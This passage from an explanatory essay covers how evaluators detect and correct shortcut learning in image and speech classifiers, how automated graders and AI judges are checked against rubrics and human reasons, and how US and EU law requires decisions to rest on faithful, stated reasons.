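A classifier can also pass this kind of test while using a shortcut inside the permitted region. When Sourget and colleagues hid the optic disc in photographs of the eye, glaucoma classifiers fell to near chance, as they should. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the whole disc, but the disc's size alone is not a sign of the disease. Yet when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups of images, the AUC of a classifier trained on the disc rose to 1.0. The classifier was evidently sensitive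 to size, which hiding the whole disc could not have shown.

### Removing or inserting the cue

The best-known cue test involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older classifier and a neural network that both did well on a standard set of 9,963 images. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the older classifier's verdict of "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its verdict from "car" to "horse".

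Removing a cue tests whether it is necessary for the verdict, and inserting it tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests give stronger evidence than a correlation because the rest of the image stays the same. But editing can leave marks, so the evaluator should make a similar edit elsewhere in the image as a control.

Liu and colleagues removed their suspected cue by reducing the background noise and evening out the volume. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on the silent parts and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings. The same treatment changed the Mandarin results by no more than 1.5 points, so it probably hadn't damaged the useful parts of the speech. About 82% is therefore a better estimate of what a classifier can learn from the speech itself.

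After one cue is removed, a classifier may still rely on another. In TORGO, Jouaiti and Ma found that features related to loudness mattered most, which could reflect microphone placement. When they equalised the loudness and retrained the classifier, its score on silence was 0.92, slightly higher than before.

### Where the cue and the label conflict

When evaluators can't edit a cue, they can sort the cases by whether it is present. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier for collapsed lungs on 1,000 X-rays, half of them from patients with the condition. Each cell gives the number of correct verdicts.

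| | Chest drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 470 of 475 | 8 of 25 |
| No collapsed lung | 12 of 25 | 460 of 475 |

Overall accuracy is 95%. In 950 images, the presence or absence of a drain points to the correct label, and the classifier gets 97.9% of these right. In the other 50, it points to the wrong label, and accuracy is 40%. The classifier does worst on people with a collapsed lung and no drain, finding 32% of them. This group matters most to patients because these people are still waiting for treatment.

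The two accuracies also give a rough estimate of how many correct verdicts rested on the drain. Suppose the classifier follows the drain in a share $w$ of cases and otherwise judges the lung, with accuracy $s$. Then

$$\text{accuracy where they agree} = w + (1-w)s, \qquad \text{accuracy where they conflict} = (1-w)s.$$

The difference between them is $w$, here about 58%. Following the drain gives the right answer only where the drain and the label agree, so about 550 of the 950 correct verdicts would have been reached by the wrong route.

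Real classifiers usually weigh several features at once, so the estimate is only a guide. It also assumes that the conflicting cases are no harder than the rest. They may be harder, because a collapsed lung without a drain may be small and difficult to see. Editing the drain out of some images would separate the effect of the drain from the effect of difficulty. The numbers are also small. With 8 correct out of 25 in the worst cell, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 17% to 52%.

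### Data from another source

A classifier that relies on a cue specific to one hospital or microphone should do worse on data from elsewhere. When Sourget and colleagues tested their chest classifiers on another dataset, those trained with the lungs hidden fell to between 0.51 and 0.63. Those trained on only the lungs did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67. A fall in accuracy on new data is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it can have other causes.

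A fixed cut-off can make a classifier miss cases even when it still ranks patients fairly well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at another and at two hospitals in Vietnam. At the second American hospital, the share of cases of fluid in the lungs that one classifier flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Its AUC for that condition, which measures how well it ranks patients, stayed above 0.82, but nearly all its scores had dropped below the cut-off chosen at the first hospital. An evaluator should check the ranking before concluding that the classifier has lost the evidence it relied on.

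Good results on new data can also mislead. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that COVID-19 classifiers owed most of their performance to shortcuts. The positive and negative training images came from separate collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The paper warns that external data may contain the same shortcuts. A classifier tested on a second dataset built the same way could therefore succeed again for the wrong reason.

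### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* marks the parts of an input that supposedly drove the verdict, usually as bright patches over an image. It takes little time and may point to a cue that nobody thought to list, so people may be tempted to use it instead of the tests.

One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the classifier's score and passes credit for it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its credit among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a credit of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The process ends at the pixels, whose credits add up to the original score:

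$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for image $x$ and $R_p$ is the credit of pixel $p$. The sum guarantees that the method has accounted for the whole score, but changing the pixels with the most credit may not change the verdict.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method to find the horse tags, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. They also grouped the maps by similarity, a procedure called SpRAy, to see how many different strategies a classifier used. This revealed a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected maps by eye. The network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make each picture square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

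In both cases, the researchers confirmed what the map suggested by changing the image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show why that confirmation is needed in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A faint watermark covered part of the image in 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures in the first condition, in half of each in the second, and in none in the third.

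The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same watermark pattern as their training pictures, and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the watermark on half the pictures of each animal scored 0.89 on both test sets.

Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. If their maps showed what a network had learned, the watermark should have stood out mainly in the first group. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while among networks that had seen the watermark in training, whether it had been useful for the task explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, gave similar results.

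This result weakens the map of the horse tag as evidence, but not the finding, which is also supported by tests that removed and inserted the tag. Visual prominence can't fully explain that map, because the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider in pictures with the same tag. Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with the methods' default settings, so other combinations of network and settings may do better. An evaluator would need to show that before relying on a map.

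The hospital study tested whether maps could help identify individual verdicts that are wrong. Chapagai and colleagues compared the most highlighted point on each map with the area that radiologists had marked as diseased. With the better classifier, the point fell inside that area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by radiologists. A highlight in the wrong place could mean that the classifier used a shortcut or that the map was inaccurate, and the map alone doesn't show which.

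They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and added this measure to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence. The detector's AUC never rose by more than 0.011. For one classifier, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the first hospital but fewer in Vietnam, so a rule learned at one site made error detection worse at the other. Keeping only the more confident half of that classifier's positive verdicts in Vietnam cut the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%.

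Even an accurate map can miss cues that a classifier uses. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that maps can't highlight something that is absent and can miss a dependence on size or overall colour. In the glaucoma case, a map marked the optic disc, which is the right place, but didn't show whether the classifier was using the cup or only the size of the disc. Maps are useful for suggesting cues to test, but a map that shows nothing suspicious is poor evidence that there are no such cues.

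### When a cue may be legitimate

Evidence that a classifier relies on a cue doesn't establish that the reliance is a mistake. Clark and colleagues argue that relying on an indirect association is not inherently a problem, and that many useful predictors work this way. For example, a genetic condition might cause both the symptoms of a disease and a harmless change visible on a scan. The change doesn't cause the disease, but a classifier could use it to find patients as long as the biology stays the same. A photographer's watermark is a less dependable cue, because its association with a subject ends when the photographer starts photographing something else.

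A stable association isn't always enough to justify using a feature. Sourget and colleagues found a classifier that seemed to use pacemakers, as well as the heart itself, to detect enlarged hearts. A hospital deciding which of its patients to examine first might accept that if the association holds among them, but a company that advertises the classifier as able to read the heart could not. Similarly, the lender that bars the use of age can't accept a classifier that relies on it, however reliably age predicts repayment.

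A classifier can use a feature to cancel that feature's effect. For example, a network can learn to detect a watermark so that the watermark doesn't affect how it classifies the dog underneath. Clark and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts reoffending and uses race or sex only to remove their influence from other information. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the rule forbids any use of the attribute or only its influence on the result. The tests can measure dependence on a feature, but the evaluator needs a view on which grounds are permitted to decide whether that dependence is a fault.

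### Correcting a shortcut

Once the evaluator has decided that a cue is not permitted, the developer can try to stop the classifier from relying on it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five ways to do this. Most need *group labels*, which record each image's correct class and whether it contains the cue. In the chest drain example, these labels would place each X-ray in one of the four cells.

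| Method | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Group labels for a balanced set |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight in training to groups with high error | Group labels for all training and validation images |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue from the network's internal representation | Cue labels for a representative sample |
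| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the cue during further training | Cue labels for a representative sample |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds altered images that break the link between cue and label | An image generator and a teacher to judge its output |

P-ClArC treats the cue as a direction $v$ in the list of numbers $a$ that represents an image inside the network. With $v$ scaled to length 1, it replaces $a$ with

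$$a' = a - v\,v^{\mathsf T}(a - z),$$

where $z$ is the average representation of images without the cue. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use the cue to tell images apart. If the real evidence lies partly in the same direction, the method removes some of that too.

CFKD alters each image just enough to change the classifier's verdict. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the correct label has also changed. If the classifier now calls a picture of an unsmiling person "smiling" because CFKD darkened a watermark, the teacher rejects the new label. CFKD adds the picture to the training data as "not smiling" and retrains the network. Nobody has to name the cue in advance, and the method can supply examples of a combination of cue and label that the original data lacks completely.

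Delzer and Bender made the comparison deliberately hard. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and in the most extreme version the cue matched the label in 98% of images. Methods based on explaining the classifier, including CFKD and both versions of ClArC, generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by an unconnected team would be useful. When the researchers used SpRAy to supply the missing group labels, it worked poorly with complex cues and very small groups.

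Choosing among corrected classifiers was also unreliable. The validation data contained only two images from each of the rarest groups, so measured accuracy on each group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right on half of all images from such a group has a one-in-four chance of scoring 100%. With 100 images from the group, its measured accuracy would usually be within about ten points of its true accuracy. Collecting more cases in which the cue and the label conflict may therefore help more than trying another correction method.

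## Checking automated graders and AI judges

Someone testing an image classifier often has to work out which reasons for a verdict are acceptable, whereas a grading rubric already lists what earns marks. Yet the standard way to evaluate an automated grader is only to compare its marks with an examiner's, without using the rubric.

That measure is *quadratic weighted kappa*. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it penalises large disagreements more heavily. If $O_{ij}$ is the number of answers that got mark $i$ from the grader and $j$ from the examiner, $E_{ij}$ the number that chance would produce, and $k$ the number of possible marks, then

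$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}.$$

A grader can score well on this measure without applying the rubric. A question worth four marks has only five possible results, so lucky matches are common. Kappa corrects for them on average but can't show which matches were lucky. Better answers also tend to be longer and more fluent, so a grader that rewards length will often give a mark close to the examiner's.

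Errors on separate criteria can also cancel out. Suppose students in an exam have to explain why washing dries fastest when spread out on a hot, windy day, with one mark for each of four points.

| Criterion | What the student wrote | Correct judgement | Grader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water evaporates | "The water evaporates" | 1 | 1 |
| Heat gives the water particles more energy | "Heat gives its particles more energy" | 1 | 1 |
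| Wind carries damp air away | "The wind knocks the drops off" | 0 | 1 |
| Spreading exposes more surface | "More of the cloth touches the air" | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **3** |

The grader accepted a wrong explanation because it mentioned wind, and rejected a right one because it lacked the words "surface area". If a grader judges each of four criteria correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all four right on 41% of answers like this one. On another 8%, its errors will cancel out and the total will still be right, so about one in six right totals will be a wrong-route verdict.

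### A judgement and a quotation for each criterion

The simplest remedy is to make the grader judge each criterion separately and quote the words it based each mark on. Someone checking the washing answer would then see "the wind knocks the drops off" quoted beside a criterion about damp air, and could look in the answer for words about surface area that the grader had missed.

Some evidence suggests that quotations also make AI judges more accurate. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark based on the Greek bar exam, on which AI judges agreed with human experts only when the judges had a rubric tied to specific passages in expert-annotated answers.

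An AI judge can assess each criterion separately within a single run, or use a new run for each criterion. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using twelve AI judges and 2,205 pairs of model responses in seven languages, with human preferences and reasons on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness. When the judges had to give reasons, using separate runs lowered their average agreement with people by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale, and every judge did worse. When they didn't have to give reasons, the choice of method made almost no difference. These judges compared responses instead of awarding marks, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison on the grading task itself.

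A grader can still determine the mark before filling in the checklist, so to test whether the rubric affected the mark, an evaluator has to change the rubric and see whether the mark changes.

### Editing the rubric

If the exam board deletes the criterion about surface area, the correct mark for the washing answer falls from 3 to 2. The faulty grader never gave credit for that point, so its mark stays at 3. If the board instead deletes the criterion about wind, the mark should stay at 3, but the grader's mark falls to 2. Either deletion exposes an error that could not be seen from the original total.

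Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, ran a related test on biology answers from GCSE-level exams, which English pupils usually take at sixteen. They changed the number of marks available, had the model grade the same answers again, and calculated

$$\text{rule sensitivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the grader's mark}|}{|\text{change the new rubric requires}|}.$$

A value of 1 means the grader followed the edit exactly. The researchers reported marks of zero separately, because a zero would stay zero even if the grader followed the change in point values.

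Some questions set a mark for each level of quality. When the researchers raised or stretched those marks, the marks awarded by all seven versions of the grader moved by 78% to 114% of the required amount. Other questions gave one mark for each correct point. When the researchers doubled the value of every point, the marks awarded moved by only 9% to 29% of the required amount. An answer with three correct points should have gone from 3 marks to 6, but at the untrained model's rate of 11% it would have reached about 3.3.

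Wu and colleagues think the graders were anchored to the number of points. This is a failure to follow the rubric, but a grader could make it after judging every point correctly. The researchers' edits changed what the points were worth, but not what a student had to write to earn them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a grader applies the criteria should therefore also delete or reverse some of them.

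The test also distinguishes between graders with similar agreement scores. The table's last column shows the average distance of rule sensitivity from 1 across six edits, so lower is better.

| Grader | Weighted kappa, new biology questions | Departure from the required change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.524 | 0.412 |
| Trained only to match marks | 0.535 | 0.402 |
| EDIT, first stage | 0.548 | 0.285 |
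| EDIT, both stages | 0.575 | 0.297 |

Training the model only to match examiners' marks hardly changed how well it followed the edited rubrics. EDIT's second stage raised agreement but slightly weakened rule-following. There were only two new biology questions, so the differences in kappa may not hold for other questions.

### Following the mark through the reasoning

Wu and colleagues built EDIT, a training method for graders, on two measurements that an evaluator with access to a model's internal probabilities could also use. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

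One measurement follows the mark as the model reasons. After each step, the researchers append the words that introduce the final mark and read off the probability $\hat p_k(m)$ that the model gives to each mark $m$. The expected mark after step $k$ is $\hat m_k = \sum_m m\,\hat p_k(m)$. If the correct mark is $m^*$, the effect of the step is

$$\Delta_k = |\hat m_{k-1} - m^*| - |\hat m_k - m^*|.$$

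A negative $\Delta_k$ means that the step moved the model's expected mark away from the correct mark. Suppose the correct mark is 3, and the expected mark falls from 2.8 to 2.1 when the grader rejects "more of the cloth touches the air". The error grows from 0.2 to 0.9, so $\Delta_k$ is −0.7, which makes this step a good candidate for repair. The same readings could reveal a grader that fixes its mark before assessing any criterion, because its expected mark would hardly move.

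The other measurement tests what each step depends on. The researchers replace the rubric or the student's answer with a placeholder and calculate how much less likely the model becomes to write the step that it wrote:

$$G_k = \log p(s_k \mid \text{full input}) - \log p(s_k \mid \text{input with one part masked}).$$

Steps that judged the answer against the rubric depended heavily on the answer, with a median $G_k$ of 0.72, while steps that only combined earlier conclusions had a median of 0.08. This is the expected pattern, although a stronger AI model, not a person, sorted the steps into the two kinds. $G_k$ measures how much a step's wording depends on the answer, not how the mark was decided, so a grader that based its marks on length could still score well by quoting the answer in every step.

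In the first stage of training, the researchers take attempts that ended in the wrong mark and find the most damaging steps, giving priority to those that depended little on the rubric, the answer or earlier steps. The model rewrites a chosen step using a checklist that quotes the evidence for each marking point. It then completes the attempt four times, and the researchers keep the rewrite if any of the four reaches the correct mark. On history questions, this worked for 22.0% of the steps that EDIT chose and 16.6% of steps chosen at random from similar positions. The measurements therefore help somewhat in locating errors, but not reliably.

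The model then trains on the successful repairs and on attempts that reached the right mark unaided. Both groups were selected by their final marks, so either could include attempts whose errors cancelled out.

The second stage rewards marks close to the examiner's and penalises reasoning during which the expected mark is too far from the correct one. In most subjects, the penalty starts when the gap reaches three-quarters of a mark. The penalty is lowest when the expected mark is right throughout, so it could also encourage a grader to decide first and write its reasons afterwards.

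On a public set of Chinese short-answer questions in history, geography and physics, EDIT raised average weighted kappa from 0.727 to 0.794. Geography and physics contributed only 30 and 25 answers, but the improvement was also clear when the researchers pooled all 37 questions. The share of marks that matched exactly rose from 38.9% to 42.9%. A grader can therefore have a kappa that many people would consider high and still give the wrong mark on more than half the answers. About 41% of the marks were off by two or more points, though most questions were worth at least 10.

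### Editing the answer

An evaluator can also keep the rubric fixed and change the student's answer. Deleting "the water evaporates" should lower the student's total by one mark, while adding a fluent but irrelevant sentence should not change it.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could pick a correct explanation over a faulty one. For questions with known answers, they had GPT-4o write a correct explanation and then a second version with one planted fault: a false fact, reversed logic, an excessive claim or a missing qualification. They then polished the style of both versions, padded the faulty one to about twice its length, or swapped the order of the two. A judge passed each of these tests only if it chose the correct explanation both before and after the change.

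The table gives results for four of the seven judges on 245 hard pairs.

| Judge | Detects false fact | Detects omission | Right despite polishing | Right despite padding | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.2% | 66.7% | 73.9% | 32.2% | 34.7% |
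| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 62.8% | 15.9% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Llama chose correctly both before and after polishing on 73.9% of pairs, so it could usually judge the plain version correctly. Its much lower score on padded pairs must therefore come mainly from the extra length.

The researchers had selected these pairs because at least one of the judges got them wrong, which exaggerates the judges' weaknesses. On 139 pairs chosen without regard to the judges' mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall but detected only 36.7% of omissions. Llama detected 56.7%, although it ranked fifth of the seven judges in overall accuracy. Only 30 of those pairs tested omissions, so the ranking on omissions is uncertain. Still, someone who needs a judge for contracts or medical advice should test how well it detects omissions rather than rely on overall accuracy.

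Essays are harder to edit because damaging one quality easily damages another. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) had a language model damage good English essays on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters independently compared each damaged essay with its original, and both correctly named the damaged criterion for all 104. This confirms that the intended damage was visible, but other qualities may also have changed.

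Huang and colleagues used these essays to look for separate criteria inside 25 small models. They averaged the difference between a model's internal numbers for the original essays and for those with damaged grammar, and called the result the grammar direction. Adding this direction to the model's calculations raised the mark. If the model applied grammar and vocabulary as separate criteria, the grammar direction should raise the mark of an essay with damaged grammar much more than the vocabulary direction does.

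The matching direction's average advantage over a mismatched one was less than a hundredth of a mark, about 2% of the effect. The result was the same for the seven models whose marks agreed best with human raters. In the longer writing tasks, the models represented some criteria in distinguishable ways, but pushing on any of these representations mostly raised the mark in general.

None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters, so larger or specially trained graders may behave differently. The models may also have reproduced the halo effect, the tendency of human raters with a good overall impression of an essay to mark it up on every criterion. Whatever the cause, a grader's marks for grammar and vocabulary may not be independent of each other.

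### Comparing the grader's reasons with a marker's

If human markers record their reasons, an evaluator can check whether an automated grader gives the same ones. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) did this for 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese. Seven models marked the emails and explained their marks. The researchers converted each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely its direction matched that of a human rater's explanation. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical.

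GPT-4o agreed most closely with that rater's marks, with a weighted kappa of 0.86, about the same as the 0.87 between two human raters. When GPT-4o and the rater gave the same mark, the average similarity of their reasons was only 0.45. OpenAI's o1 agreed much less on marks, with a kappa of 0.66, but its reasons had a similarity of 0.60 to the rater's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that reasons are more similar when marks match, but their figures don't support this. For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the marks differed by one than when they were equal, though one of the six had only a single email in that group. The measure is also poorly suited to this purpose because, before comparing the texts, the researchers removed common words using a standard list that includes "not". "The student did not answer the question" and "the student did answer the question" would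 therefore look identical.

### Matching reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more exact way to compare human reasons with those of AI judges that choose between two responses. GPT-5 split each human explanation in the HelpSteer3 dataset into separate, specific reasons, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven of them. A judge then had to list five reasons before its verdict. Another model scored how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human reason, from 0 to 1.

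Let $s_{ij}$ be the score for human reason $i$ and the judge's reason $j$. In a matching $\pi$, each reason can appear only once, so a vague reason can't earn credit for several human ones. For a case with $n$ human reasons, *rationale consistency* is

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij},$$

which the researchers average over all cases. A judge limited to five reasons can score at most 5/7, or 71%, on a case with seven human reasons.

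In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a message about playing in advance. Human experts preferred response B and gave four reasons: response A never named the game, used unsuitable hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. Three of o3's reasons matched the experts', for a score of 75%. None of o3-mini's matched. It praised B's emoji and labels, and it credited B for saying that its advertisements were under 100 characters but did not count them.

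Across all the cases, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Rationale consistency can distinguish judges with similar accuracy because a judge is unlikely to match several specific human reasons by luck or from surface cues. Even the best models scored only about 40%, although some of their unmatched reasons may have been good ones the experts hadn't written down.

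Training a judge only to pick the right response made its reasons worse. On the HelpSteer3 cases, rationale consistency fell from 25% before training to 21% after. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for matching human reasons. The reward for reasons sums $P_k$, the share of the first $k$ reasons that match, over every position $k$ that holds a match, then divides by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons, matches in first and third place earn (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42, while matches in third and fourth place earn 0.21. The judge therefore earns more by putting its strongest reasons first. However, extra reasons at the end never reduce the reward, so a judge could pad its list.

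This training raised rationale consistency to 37% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. It also improved verdicts. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger of two trained judges reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for the version trained on verdicts alone. Rationale consistency barely improved on creative writing, rising from 24% before training to 25%, though training on verdicts alone lowered it to 17%.

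The measure compares a judge's stated reasons with a person's, so it doesn't establish that the judge used those reasons to reach its verdict. Training on the measure may teach a judge to check the same things people do, or only to imitate their explanations. The trained judges' better verdicts are some evidence that they learned more than wording.

### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

A reader who has no human reasons to compare with an AI judge's rationale can instead check whether the rationale supports the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues show that this check misses most wrong verdicts. They gave annotators 390 rationales by AI judges, without the request or the responses, and asked which response each rationale favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, annotators inferred that same verdict from 87% of the rationales and the right one from only 2%.

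A coherent rationale therefore doesn't indicate a correct verdict. Comparing the rationale with human reasons is more informative, though far from decisive. Rationales for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39% of the human reasoning by an automatic measure, while those for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23%.

"Wrong" here means the judge disagreed with a single annotator, whose choice another person had reviewed. Many disagreements involved ties. For example, annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, but the judges predicted ties far less often.

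Consulting several judges may not correct their errors. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, and a majority vote of the five did no better than the best judge alone. Ten of the twelve judges also favoured longer responses more often than people did. On overall quality, this gap between judges and people was 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, but it disappeared when the lengths were similar. Longer responses also differ in content, so isolating the effect of length would require a test that pads responses without adding content.

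### Legal reasoning and correct predictions

Court cases let researchers compare a model's reasoning with reasons that judges have written out in full. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict whether the court found a violation. The court asks whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning at each step with the court's and scored it from 1 to 5.

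The students assessed 22 cases under three kinds of instruction. When a legal expert spelled out the steps, the average reasoning score rose from 3.95 to 4.45, but accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also have been 77% accurate. Across 60 assessments, reasoning quality had almost no correlation with correct predictions (0.08).

With so few cases, and most scores near the top of the scale, the study could easily have missed a modest link. The model also lacked some information the court had. In a Turkish case about printouts sent to a prisoner, its analysis of whether the law allowed the restriction was vague, and it relied on a lower court's ruling that a higher court had overturned. The European court settled the point in one sentence because neither side disputed it, but the model had not seen that they agreed. The results are therefore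 better evidence against using accuracy as a measure of legal reasoning than evidence that good reasoning doesn't help.

Raina and colleagues also had three AI judges score the reasoning. The judges agreed with one another more than the students did, but their scores for the steps correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the students' average. Noise in the students' scores may explain part of this weak correlation, since students often differed by a point. Even so, agreement among AI judges can't replace comparing their scores with people's.

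Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, studied a classifier that predicts violations without writing reasons. They used two methods to extract the passages that seemed to drive each prediction, and tested whether those passages were faithful, meaning that the classifier relied on them. The passages are sufficient if the classifier is as confident with them alone as with the whole text, and important if its confidence drops without them.

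One legal expert marked the passages that supported a violation in ten cases. Another judged whether each set of passages, from the first expert or from the software, supported the outcome and was enough to decide it. The software's passages did well on the tests of faithfulness but differed substantially from the experts' reasons. The software may have correctly identified what the classifier relied on. If so, the classifier was predicting violations on grounds that a lawyer would not give.

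## Meeting legal duties to give reasons

A court that finds a violation has to explain why. Many lenders, employers and public bodies have a similar duty when they make decisions about people, even if they use software to decide.

Such duties help people challenge mistaken decisions. Someone who learns that a lender refused them over a missed payment can show that they made the payment. A judge who knows the ground for a decision can check whether the law allows that ground. Having to write reasons down also makes forbidden grounds harder to use, because an official can't openly write "too old".

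A correct outcome serves none of these purposes. If a lender refuses an applicant who would have defaulted, the applicant still can't tell whether the lender used false information, and a court can't tell whether the lender used the applicant's age.

### The same order for a different reason

The leading US case is *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was overseeing a utility company's reorganisation when the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers exchange these shares on the same terms as other shareholders. It based this decision on rules it believed courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust.

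The Supreme Court held that the earlier cases didn't go that far. In court, the SEC's lawyers defended the order by pointing to the agency's experience with reorganisations. The justices accepted that this experience might justify the order, but sent the case back because the SEC hadn't relied on it when making the order. Under the *Chenery* rule, courts judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it. The SEC then made the same order, this time citing its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

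Lower courts get more leeway, as the 1943 opinion notes. An appeal court upholds a correct judgment even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, because the appeal court can apply the law itself. But it can't make a policy choice that Congress has left to an agency.

Judges also try not to overturn decisions over mistakes that made no difference. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' benefits, the Supreme Court held that the person challenging a decision must normally show that an error was harmful. Applied broadly, this *harmless-error* rule would override *Chenery*, because an agency could call any bad reason harmless if the outcome was right.

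Under *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), a court may not uphold an agency's decision that rests on a faulty ground merely because the outcome looks justified. It may uphold the decision if the law left the agency only one possible outcome. In that case, an appeal court had found that a banking regulator applied the wrong legal test when it banned an executive from the industry, but had upheld the ban because the evidence supported it, and the Supreme Court reversed.

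Suppose a program refuses someone a heating grant because of their postcode, which the rules don't mention. If the claimant is below the minimum age for the grant, refusal was the only lawful result, so the bad reason didn't change the outcome. If officials have discretion over who gets the grant, they must decide again.

The *Chenery* rule holds an agency to its stated reasons. American courts usually test whether those reasons are valid, but rarely whether they are faithful, meaning the agency's real reasons. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is an exception. The commerce secretary said that a citizenship question on the census would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question before anyone raised that reason, and that his department had looked for an agency to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived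 and sent the decision back.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

European law on automated decisions goes further and requires the reasons given to be faithful. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

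Often one company calculates a credit score and another, such as a lender, uses it to turn a customer away. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the score counts as an automated decision if the other company draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could have said it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because it hadn't calculated it.

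The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles much of what the person can then demand. A mobile phone company refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It also sent her a score that contradicted the decision by indicating very good credit standing.

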